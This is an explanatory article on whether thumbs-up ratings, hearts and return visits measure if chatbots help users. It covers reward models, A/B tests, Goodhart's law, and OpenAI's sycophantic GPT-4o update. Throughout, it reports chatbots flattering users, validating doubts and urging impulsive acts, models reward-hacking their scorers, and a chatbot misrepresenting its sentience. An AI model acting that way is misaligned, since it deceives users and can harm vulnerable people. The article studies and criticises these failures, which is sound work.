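# Thumbs-up ratings and return visits as measures of whether chatbots and AI companions help their users

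## What chatbot makers measure and how it shapes their models

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and uses those predictions to produce text. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants. Others are companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Examples include Replika and the AI characters Meta hosts on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The two categories overlap, since many people also confide in assistants.

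The companies that run chatbots judge them partly by whether users approve of the replies and whether users come back. Both are easy to measure, and they serve as proxies for whether the chatbot helps people, which is hard to measure. Some people think these proxies are good enough. Others would trust them only alongside other checks, and still others would rather measure users' long-term wellbeing or ask whether the chatbot served what its users care about.

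### The signals

An approval signal is a user's immediate verdict on a reply or a conversation. The most familiar is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a reply. A click shows that someone reacted strongly enough to bother, but clicks are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations in a chat tool for software developers. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant and found 65 dislikes. In the same sessions, users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. Even if only a small fraction of those repeats followed a bad answer, the dislike button missed most of the dissatisfaction.

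When users do click thumbs-up, they may click it on a message other than the one that helped them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta develops its social chatbots, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, then give it to the concrete answer that comes later. Users also tend to click as they are leaving, when the last message is often a compliment or a good night. A thumbs-up may therefore reflect the user's opinion of the whole conversation, even though it is recorded as a rating of one reply.

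A heart reaction has the same weakness and a narrower meaning. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that people leave hearts on roughly 0.1% of messages on the Meta AI assistant, and that the hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI.

Asking users to choose between two replies to the same message avoids some of these problems, because the difficulty of the question and the user's mood are the same for both. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a personal page of notes on a Wall Street Journal article, ziyunli quotes the newspaper as reporting that ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day. But the choice doesn't show whether either reply was good, and the user makes it before acting on the advice.

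Companies can also infer approval from what people do after a reply. A user who rephrases the question probably didn't get what they wanted. But behaviour is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who shares a reply may be pleased with it or complaining about it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training a model on the content of users' follow-up messages improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

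Companies can measure conversation length without asking users for a rating. It is one measure of engagement, or how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes, sessions or days. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), for instance, defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. Length doesn't show why the person stayed, and a quick, correct answer makes for a short conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who were already deeply absorbed may account for both the messages and the length, but a company that looked only at length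 would still count those conversations among its best.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This is usually called retention, the share of users who are still using a product a set number of days after they started. The number of days varies widely. Some teams look at the next day, while Han and colleagues count a user as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14. Companies also count daily, weekly and monthly active users, which mixes returning users with new ones.

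Retention, unlike a thumbs-up, shows that a person chose to open the app again after time away from it. It doesn't show whether they returned because the chatbot was useful or for another reason, such as habit, loneliness or the lack of anyone else to ask. It also doesn't distinguish people who leave because the chatbot solved their problem from people who leave in disgust.

### From signal to training reward

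Developers can use a signal in a product in three ways, and training has the deepest effect. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually show it examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a message, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make it more likely to write the kind of reply that scored well. They repeat this many thousands of times.

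Somebody has to supply the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Nobody can read every reply that a model writes in training, so the developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate a reply. A common form gives each reply a single number, r, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

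P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer reply A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher, and to about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Chatbot makers then use the reward model's scores in place of people's choices.

The people who choose between replies are often paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue for using signals from the product itself because annotators' priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. The technique is almost the same, but the reward model predicts the chance that a reply will draw a thumbs-up, a heart or another message, rather than which reply an annotator will pick.

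A chatbot's behavior closely reflects what its developers choose to predict. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) compared reward models with different targets on live users over thirty days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and another whether the user would refrain from asking for a new version of the reply. The first lengthened conversations far more.

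A reward model is also only a predictor, and it makes mistakes. Under enough training pressure, a chatbot drifts towards replies that exploit those mistakes, raising its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. Nie and colleagues judged their models of user signals too easy to hack for direct use in reinforcement learning, so they used them to help rank candidate replies and kept the best as training examples.

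### A worked example

Developers rarely rely on a single reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its rewards try to cover, and says that their relative weighting shapes how the finished model behaves. The simplest way to combine two rewards is a weighted sum:

R = w_h·H + w_u·U

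Here H is a reply's helpfulness as rated by annotators or a model that imitates them, and U is predicted user approval. The weights w_h and w_u set how much each counts.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine, and it isn't. An honest reply explains what is wrong with the ending, while a flattering one calls the story wonderful and suggests a few magazines. Suppose w_h is fixed at 0.7.

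| Reply | H | U | R when w_u = 0.1 | R when w_u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Training favours the honest reply by a clear margin when approval has the lower weight, but narrowly favours the flattering one when it has the higher weight. The honest reply scores 0.2 higher on helpfulness, which adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to its relative score, and 0.5 lower on approval, so the two replies tie when the approval weight w_u = 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28.

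Both replies are the same in the two columns, and the imaginary company never decided to build a flatterer. Helpfulness always had more than twice the weight of approval. The winning reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests don't justify. The weights are plausible, since Han and colleagues set helpfulness at 0.7 and tried both 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts, and OpenAI partly blamed a new thumbs-based reward for the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

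### Tests and targets

The second way these measures shape models is through A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

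In Meta's tests, Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic and the old one to another 10%, then compared the groups over seven days on two measures. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of periods in which a user was active. If the periods are days, someone who chatted on three days out of seven scores 3/7. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. A version that drove casual users away could therefore raise depth, so it makes sense to look at both. Seven of the eight models they tested after the public launch beat the previous one, by up to 8.8% on breadth and 19.4% on depth.

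Small gains of this sort add up. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe eight rounds of A/B tests on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health support chatbot. Each round lasted about 48 hours. The team discarded any version that did worse on safety and sycophancy checks, then kept the remaining version that most improved next-day retention, if any did. Only two rounds gave a convincing result on their own, but all eight together raised next-day retention by an estimated 13.2%. This estimate is corrected for the luck that usually contributes to the best version's result; the uncorrected figure was 29.4%.

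An A/B test gives strong evidence about what it measures, but it can't detect effects that the company didn't record or that appear after the test ends. A week-long test, for example, may be too short to show whether users become less lonely.

Business targets are the third route, and they influence which test results matter most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some staff wondered why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and that October a memo to employees set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to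 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

The standard worry about these targets is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Targeting a measure rewards anything that raises it, even if it does nothing for the original goal.

When Meta developed the twelfth version of its social chatbot, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against the reward model, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The target Meta missed was engagement, which is itself a proxy, so the episode is not evidence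 about whether engagement tracks users' wellbeing.

### What "helped" can mean

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them over time, as distinct from how they feel during a chat. People who study it disagree about what it consists of, and three accounts are relevant here. On the first, people are better off if they feel more pleasure and less distress. On the second, they are better off if they are more satisfied with their life as a whole. On the third, the eudaimonic account, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing, they are better off if they live in accord with what they value, including their relationships, their growth and their sense of purpose.

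A chatbot can help someone in one of these senses but not in another. A man who has fallen out with his brother might talk it over with a chatbot every night and go to bed feeling calmer. Six months later he may be no more satisfied with his life, because the quarrel is still unresolved. If he believes that a decent brother would pick up the phone, then a chatbot that gets him to call has helped him in the eudaimonic sense, even if the call upsets him that evening. A thumbs-up at bedtime reflects at most how he feels, and only indirectly, because he is rating a reply rather than his mood.

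Researchers who want to measure the person, and not the reply, mostly use short questionnaires:

- The UCLA Loneliness Scale asks how often people feel, for example, left out or short of companionship; a higher score means more loneliness.
- The WHO-5 asks how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives; a higher score means better wellbeing.
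- The PHQ (Patient Health Questionnaire) asks about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks; its nine-question form, the PHQ-9, runs from 0 to 27, and higher is worse.
- The GAD (Generalized Anxiety Disorder) scale does the same for anxiety; its seven-question form runs from 0 to 21.

None of the four questionnaires covers whether people are living by their own values. They are also much harder to collect than clicks, since people have to fill them in at least twice, weeks apart, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. Zhu and colleagues give this as their reason for using next-day retention instead of the PHQ-9 to choose between versions of Ash. They argue that retention is an adequate proxy, citing a link between heavier use of Ash and improvement on the PHQ-9. They also call it "a convenient proxy" and say the outcomes they ultimately care about, such as a change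 in symptoms, emerge too slowly to optimise against.

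## The view that ratings and return visits show users are helped

Ratings and return visits are a convenient way to judge a chatbot, and they also come from people who know things that nobody else does. A man who asks how to tell his sister that he won't be at her wedding knows what she is like, what they last argued about, and whether he wants to keep the peace. A paid annotator who compares two replies to his message knows only what he wrote. If the man gives one reply a thumbs-up and comes back a week later with another problem, it is natural to conclude that the chatbot helped him.

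Han and colleagues prefer users' signals to annotators' choices because users have goals, circumstances and values that researchers' guidelines may not anticipate.

People can also leave a chatbot that doesn't help them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,908 American adults who use AI chatbots and found that they used 2.6 different products on average. Someone who gets poor answers from one chatbot probably already uses another, so it would be odd for them to keep returning to the first. This argument is weaker for companions. A woman who has spent two years telling a Replika character about her life can't easily take that shared history to a competitor, and she may stay to keep it.

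Ratings can also supply a large amount of data. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025), a summary of research on how people use it. If users rated the reply to one message in a thousand, OpenAI would collect 18 million ratings a week without paying anyone for them.

The remaining argument for clicks and return visits is that they seem to let each user judge by his or her own standard. A company that set out to make its users' lives more meaningful would instead have to decide what a meaningful life is and apply that definition to hundreds of millions of people who hadn't asked for one.

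Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if people value something and an observer can't see why, the observer is missing something. "You just haven't come up with the framework yet for understanding why," 404 Media quotes him as saying. His example was that people use Meta's assistant to prepare for hard conversations with a girlfriend or a boss. This reasoning infers what people value from what they choose, which economists call revealed preference.

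It is a good reply to a critic who merely finds other people's tastes odd, but it's less convincing when users can't see the consequences of their choices. The man with the sister will find out whether she is still speaking to him. He'll have more trouble telling whether a year of nightly chats has made him less likely to ring his friends, because he can't see how often he would have rung them without the chats.

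OpenAI said in August 2025 that it tracks return visits because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It has also said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The two claims are compatible, since people open a dictionary often and close it quickly. OpenAI says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. Its commercial argument is that its goals match its users', because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will keep subscribing.

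That reasoning fits subscribers best, since they can cancel. But OpenAI also has a free tier supported by advertising and commerce, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026). Friar says the advertisements must be clearly labelled and useful, but a free user's visit can earn money whether or not the chatbot's answer was good. Friar also writes that people use AI systems more persistently as the systems move "from novelty to habit", and that this predictability strengthens the company's finances. Habitual use is just as predictable when the habit is bad for the user.

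OpenAI holds a qualified version of this view. In its August post, it concedes that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and it promises better measures of long-term usefulness.

### How satisfied users are

The broadest evidence that people like chatbots' responses comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economic researchers and a Harvard economist. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations that adults had on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and July 2025. To estimate satisfaction, they had a language model label each exchange good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. In late 2024, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by about three to one. By July 2025, the ratio was more than four to one, according to *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, Solveo's blog post on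 the study.

Users' explicit ratings agree with the labels on at least one comparison. Chatterji and colleagues separated messages that ask ChatGPT for information or advice from messages that tell it to do something, such as draft an email. The first kind did better on both measures, according to a passage National Review quotes from the paper.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users also became more active the longer they had been on the service, and attributes this to better models and to people discovering new uses. One would expect this of a useful tool, but not of a novelty that people try and forget.

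The satisfaction labels are shaky, though, because people who labelled a test set of 149 conversations by hand hardly agreed with each other about the quality of the exchanges. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study's methods, gives their agreement as 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement among people, it's hard to tell how often the language model's labels are right. The upward trend is easier to believe than the exact ratio, because the model's errors probably affected earlier and later messages in much the same way.

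The differences between topics are also hard to interpret. Self-expression, a category that covers relationships, personal reflection, games and role play, had more than seven good exchanges for every bad one. Technical help had 2.7, and multimedia, which includes making images, had 1.7. ChatGPT may be better at talking about feelings than at fixing code, but part of the gap could come from how easily users notice a failure. Someone whose code crashes finds out within a minute and complains, while someone who gets poor advice about a marriage may feel understood and thank the chatbot.

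### What users would want in exchange

Economists also estimate how much people value something they get for free by asking how much money they would need to go without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each respondent whether they would give up ChatGPT and every similar AI tool for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The team used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate how much compensation users would need.

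In March 2026, the median amount users would accept to give up chatbots for a month was about $11.40. The mean was $124.50, much higher because a minority value chatbots very highly. Twelve percent turned down even $500, and if each of them counts as wanting exactly $500, they contribute roughly $60 of the mean.

Multiplying the mean by 115 million American users and by twelve months gives an annual value of about $172 billion, up from $116 billion in July 2025. For comparison, consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, where the same team tracks the figure, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while average value per user had fallen slightly.

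Frequent users say they value chatbots more, which is the survey's best support for return visits as a measure. How often people used chatbots predicted their valuations better than anything else in the survey. The median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent ones. People who used chatbots for self-expression also wanted more compensation than those who didn't.

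However, nobody in the survey gave up anything or received any money, and people may choose differently when the offer is real. The sum also reflects how much people want to keep the chatbot, and people can want something without liking it or benefiting from it. A heavy smoker, for example, might ask for a lot of money to stop for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem by listing "digital addiction" among the effects their estimate leaves out.

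### XiaoIce's long conversations

Companies built chatbots on this view well before ChatGPT. Microsoft released XiaoIce, a social chatbot, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) explains that its designers judged XiaoIce by the number of active users and by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges between user and chatbot in one sitting.

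The designers knew the count could mislead. A chatbot can keep people talking for a while with bland replies that invite an answer, but few will want to talk to it again. Useful skills often lower the count at first because they let people finish a task sooner. The designers therefore averaged the count across millions of users, typically over one to six months, hoping to measure long-term engagement.

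By 2018 the average XiaoIce session in China had reached 23 exchanges. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, concluded that the high averages and long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". But the longest session in their data from China is weak evidence for that conclusion. It lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 exchanges, or about one every 15 seconds. The user may have been trying to win a bet or may have been in serious distress, and the session would raise the average in either case.

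### Chai's experiments

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 its researchers went further than XiaoIce's designers by using user behaviour to choose the chatbots' replies, as they describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*.

The researchers labeled replies as engaging or unengaging without asking anyone to rate them. In the simplest version, the last reply before a user stopped talking counted as a failure, and all earlier replies in the conversation counted as successes. Counting the last two replies as failures worked somewhat better. In a second set of labels, a reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the retry button, which asks the chatbot for a different reply. The researchers then trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the text.

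Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, left the chatbot itself unchanged. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model further trained on novels because the researchers found that training it on ordinary dialogue made it dull.

Selection lengthened conversations by as much as 70%. The more informative experiment followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with having none at all:

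| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase means that 13 were.

The researchers write in their abstract that longer conversations translate into higher retention, but the table doesn't fit that claim well. The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Leaving a reply alone is a mild form of approval, and selecting for it raised retention about twice as much as selecting for longer conversations, although it hardly lengthened them. The last two retention figures are too close to tell apart, since each has a margin of about 4.5 points. This is some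 of the better evidence for the view, because Chai assigned the versions to different groups of users and waited a month. It also suggests that a company interested in return visits shouldn't use conversation length as a substitute measure.

Star ratings were less useful. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length, while one that predicted three stars or more increased it by 9.8%. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have mattered more than finding ones they loved. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, although the replies were no worse.

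Chai's researchers state that the critical property of a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is, and by that standard they succeeded. They didn't claim to improve users' lives. People don't usually expect the makers of a comedy series to prove that its viewers are better off a month later, but Chai's chatbots also play friends and mentors, and people may reasonably expect more from those.

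### Meta's hearts

Han and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of a company training a general assistant on approval. They wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they checked theirs against retention. For each new user of the Meta AI assistant, they compared reactions on the first day with whether the person was active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for differences such as the number of messages sent.

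A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of being active in that later period. The same rise in the thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. Odds aren't the same as probabilities. If 20 in 100 users would normally return, 8% higher odds means that about 21 do. The correlation also doesn't show that the replies that earned hearts brought anyone back. Someone who is friendly and curious about the assistant on the first day may be more likely both to leave hearts and to stay.

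The researchers then trained a reward model on a million conversations, a tenth of which contained a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the number of hearts that users left. Meta could therefore predict fairly well how a new version would change the number of hearts before anybody used it.

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and randomly assigned users to the versions. Each version answered at least a million messages.

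| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users left more hearts, but the larger increase was only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, and the smaller one was barely statistically significant.

Han and colleagues calculate that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. The score comes from a second reward model, which predicts what annotators would prefer. Percentage changes in this score mean little because the scale has no natural zero, but the gap between two scores is easier to interpret. Under the standard formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would pick the typical reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

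Training on hearts taught the assistant to say goodbye, whereas people who worry about chatbots trained on approval usually expect them to keep users talking. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over, including to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

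Replies also became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where an optimist could say that warmth is most of what people want. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave the assistant a lower score for refusing a request it should refuse. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style, and they advise combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

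This weakens the argument that user signals are free of a company's idea of what is good. Meta chose to count the hearts users gave, and it could have counted something else. If it had trained the assistant to avoid thumbs-down clicks, or to bring people back the next day, users with the same tastes might have ended up with a different assistant. Chai's three reward models are another example, since they had very different effects on length and retention.

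Han and colleagues say they don't claim to be optimising users' true satisfaction, and they call hearts a practical proxy. Their randomised test measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether the warmer assistant brought more people back. A rough calculation suggests that any such effect would be tiny. The 28% gain is a rise of 0.028 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart. On the first day, a heart ratio 10 points higher is associated with 8% higher odds of return. If that correlation is entirely causal, and the heart ratio means a user's share of messages with a heart, a rise of 0.028 points would increase the odds of return by about 0.02%.

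### From return to benefit

Meta's correlation and Chai's experiment both support the claim that approval predicts return visits. Neither team measured loneliness, mood, or anything else about users' lives outside the app. Nor did Nie and colleagues in Meta's later work on social chatbots, where they treat gains in the breadth and depth of engagement as the main signs of success. To conclude from return visits that users were helped, all of them would also have to assume that people mostly return to things that do them good.

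Return rates depend on what a chatbot is for. *GCAgent* (2026) describes a system that adds AI agents to group chats. The agents built for entertainment, which offer companionship and casual conversation, kept 25% of their users the next day, compared with 9% for agents built to be useful. More people want to chat every day than need a practical task done every day, so this gap is not good evidence that the entertainment agents helped people almost three times as often. Defenders of return rates can accept this and still use them to compare two versions of a chatbot that serve the same purpose, as Zhu and colleagues do for the mental-health chatbot Ash.

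Their case for doing so is the most careful of any company's here, because they tie return visits to a measure of the person. They say that the link between heavier use of Ash and improvement on the PHQ-9 fits the wider research on digital mental-health tools. They add that getting people to use Ash at all is currently the main obstacle, and that enough users have to return before anyone can measure a long-term clinical effect. This seems right, within limits, since a therapist can cure few clients who never book a second appointment.

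But people who are recovering may find it easier to keep up with an app, and people who are getting worse may give up on it, so the link could arise even if Ash did nothing. Even if using Ash does reduce depression, the link comes from people who had their own reasons for returning, and it may not hold when developers change the chatbot so that more people return. They may do this by making the conversations more useful, or by ending each one on a question that the user will want to answer tomorrow. Next-day retention would rise in both cases, but there is no reason to expect the same improvement in depression. To tell which kind of change it had made, Slingshot would have to follow users of the old and new versions for some weeks and compare their PHQ-9 scores, which is the slow and expensive measurement that retention was supposed to replace.

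## The view that ratings are useful only with checks: the GPT-4o update and what followed

A company can keep using ratings and return visits without basing any decision on them alone. Slingshot, for example, discards versions of Ash that do worse on sycophancy checks before comparing retention among the rest. OpenAI publicly adopted the same position after problems with its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

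### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. By early May 2025, a year after releasing it, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small training changes that staff had first tested separately. OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday the 24th and finished the next day.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot said it had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI said the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Someone furious with his boss who wants help with a resignation letter at one in the morning might well give such a reply a thumbs-up.

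Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation OpenAI published that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May.

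According to the longer account, approval signals failed twice. The first time was in training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. An older, primary reward had been limiting sycophancy, and OpenAI believes the new changes together weakened its influence. The flattering reply to the short-story writer in the invented example wins in the same way.

The second failure came when OpenAI decided whether to launch. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by thumbs-ups, so the test wasn't an independent check on the training. A model that had learned to flatter would have an advantage at both stages.

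The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined. OpenAI's explanation doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, which would be the best way to tell how much the reward mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are less tentative, writing that OpenAI's teams examined the update and identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

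OpenAI had been relying on user signals for some time before April. The Wall Street Journal story in ziyunli's notes reports that staff called training on users' choices between pairs of replies "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that they trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. Users loved the model anyway, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned against overusing them. OpenAI could therefore tell little from a large gain in popularity about whether the model had become more capable. The lack of progress in science isn't damning, though, because a more pleasant manner is worth something to users.

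### What the testers noticed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their November 2025 investigation. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and gave those to some users. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

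Return visits therefore didn't correct the error in the ratings. People didn't use the flattering model less during OpenAI's test, though they may tire of flattery and do so over several months.

HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. They thought it tried too hard to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

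The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although some were concerned about tone and style and some felt the behaviour was "slightly off". Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and no rule about who could stop a launch. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. If nobody at OpenAI identified the problem, the company mainly needed a test. But if a team identified it and was overruled because of the usage figures, a test result might have been overruled too, so OpenAI also needed a rule about who could stop a launch.

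The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to, because the version OpenAI restored, a late-March one called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and it remained the default for hundreds of millions of people a day.

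This points to a weakness in A/B tests, which usually compare a new version with the one people are already using. In April that was presumably GG, so even a test designed to detect flattery would have shown only whether HH flattered people more than GG did. If each version is slightly more sycophantic than the last, every one can pass its comparison and the company can still end up with a much more sycophantic model than it started with.

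A/B tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If it gave a new version to 10,000 people and kept another 10,000 on the old one, about seven people on the old version would show such signs. If the new version doubled the rate, about 14 people on it would, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A rise in daily return from 50% to 52% would be fairly clear in the same test, so the company would be much more likely to notice the commercial benefit than the harm.

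Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often such crises happen or how many would have happened without a chatbot. HH also can't be the main explanation, because it was live for only a few days. If sycophancy contributed to the crises that spring and summer, GG is the more likely source.

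### Letting other evidence block a launch

OpenAI still considered user feedback useful. It said a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and that the company was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. But it promised to change which evidence could stop a launch. Previously, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI said that from May 2025 it would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It committed to block launches over these problems based on imperfect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

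This is a stronger rule than giving sycophancy a penalty in the training reward. In a weighted sum, a reply can make up for any fault by earning enough approval. A blocking test doesn't allow this. The company chooses the version v with the highest approval U(v), but only from versions that satisfy

S(v) ≤ s

where S(v) is the share of replies that are sycophantic in a test, and s is the highest share the company will accept. Suppose that s is 6%, and that three versions have approval scores of 60, 64 and 70 and sycophancy rates of 3%, 5.8% and 12%. A company that looked only at approval would launch the third version, but under the rule it launches the second.

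Even with the rule, the company in the example chooses a version just inside the limit, because flattery still raises approval and the company still uses approval to choose among the versions that pass. The rule also does nothing about faults that S doesn't measure.

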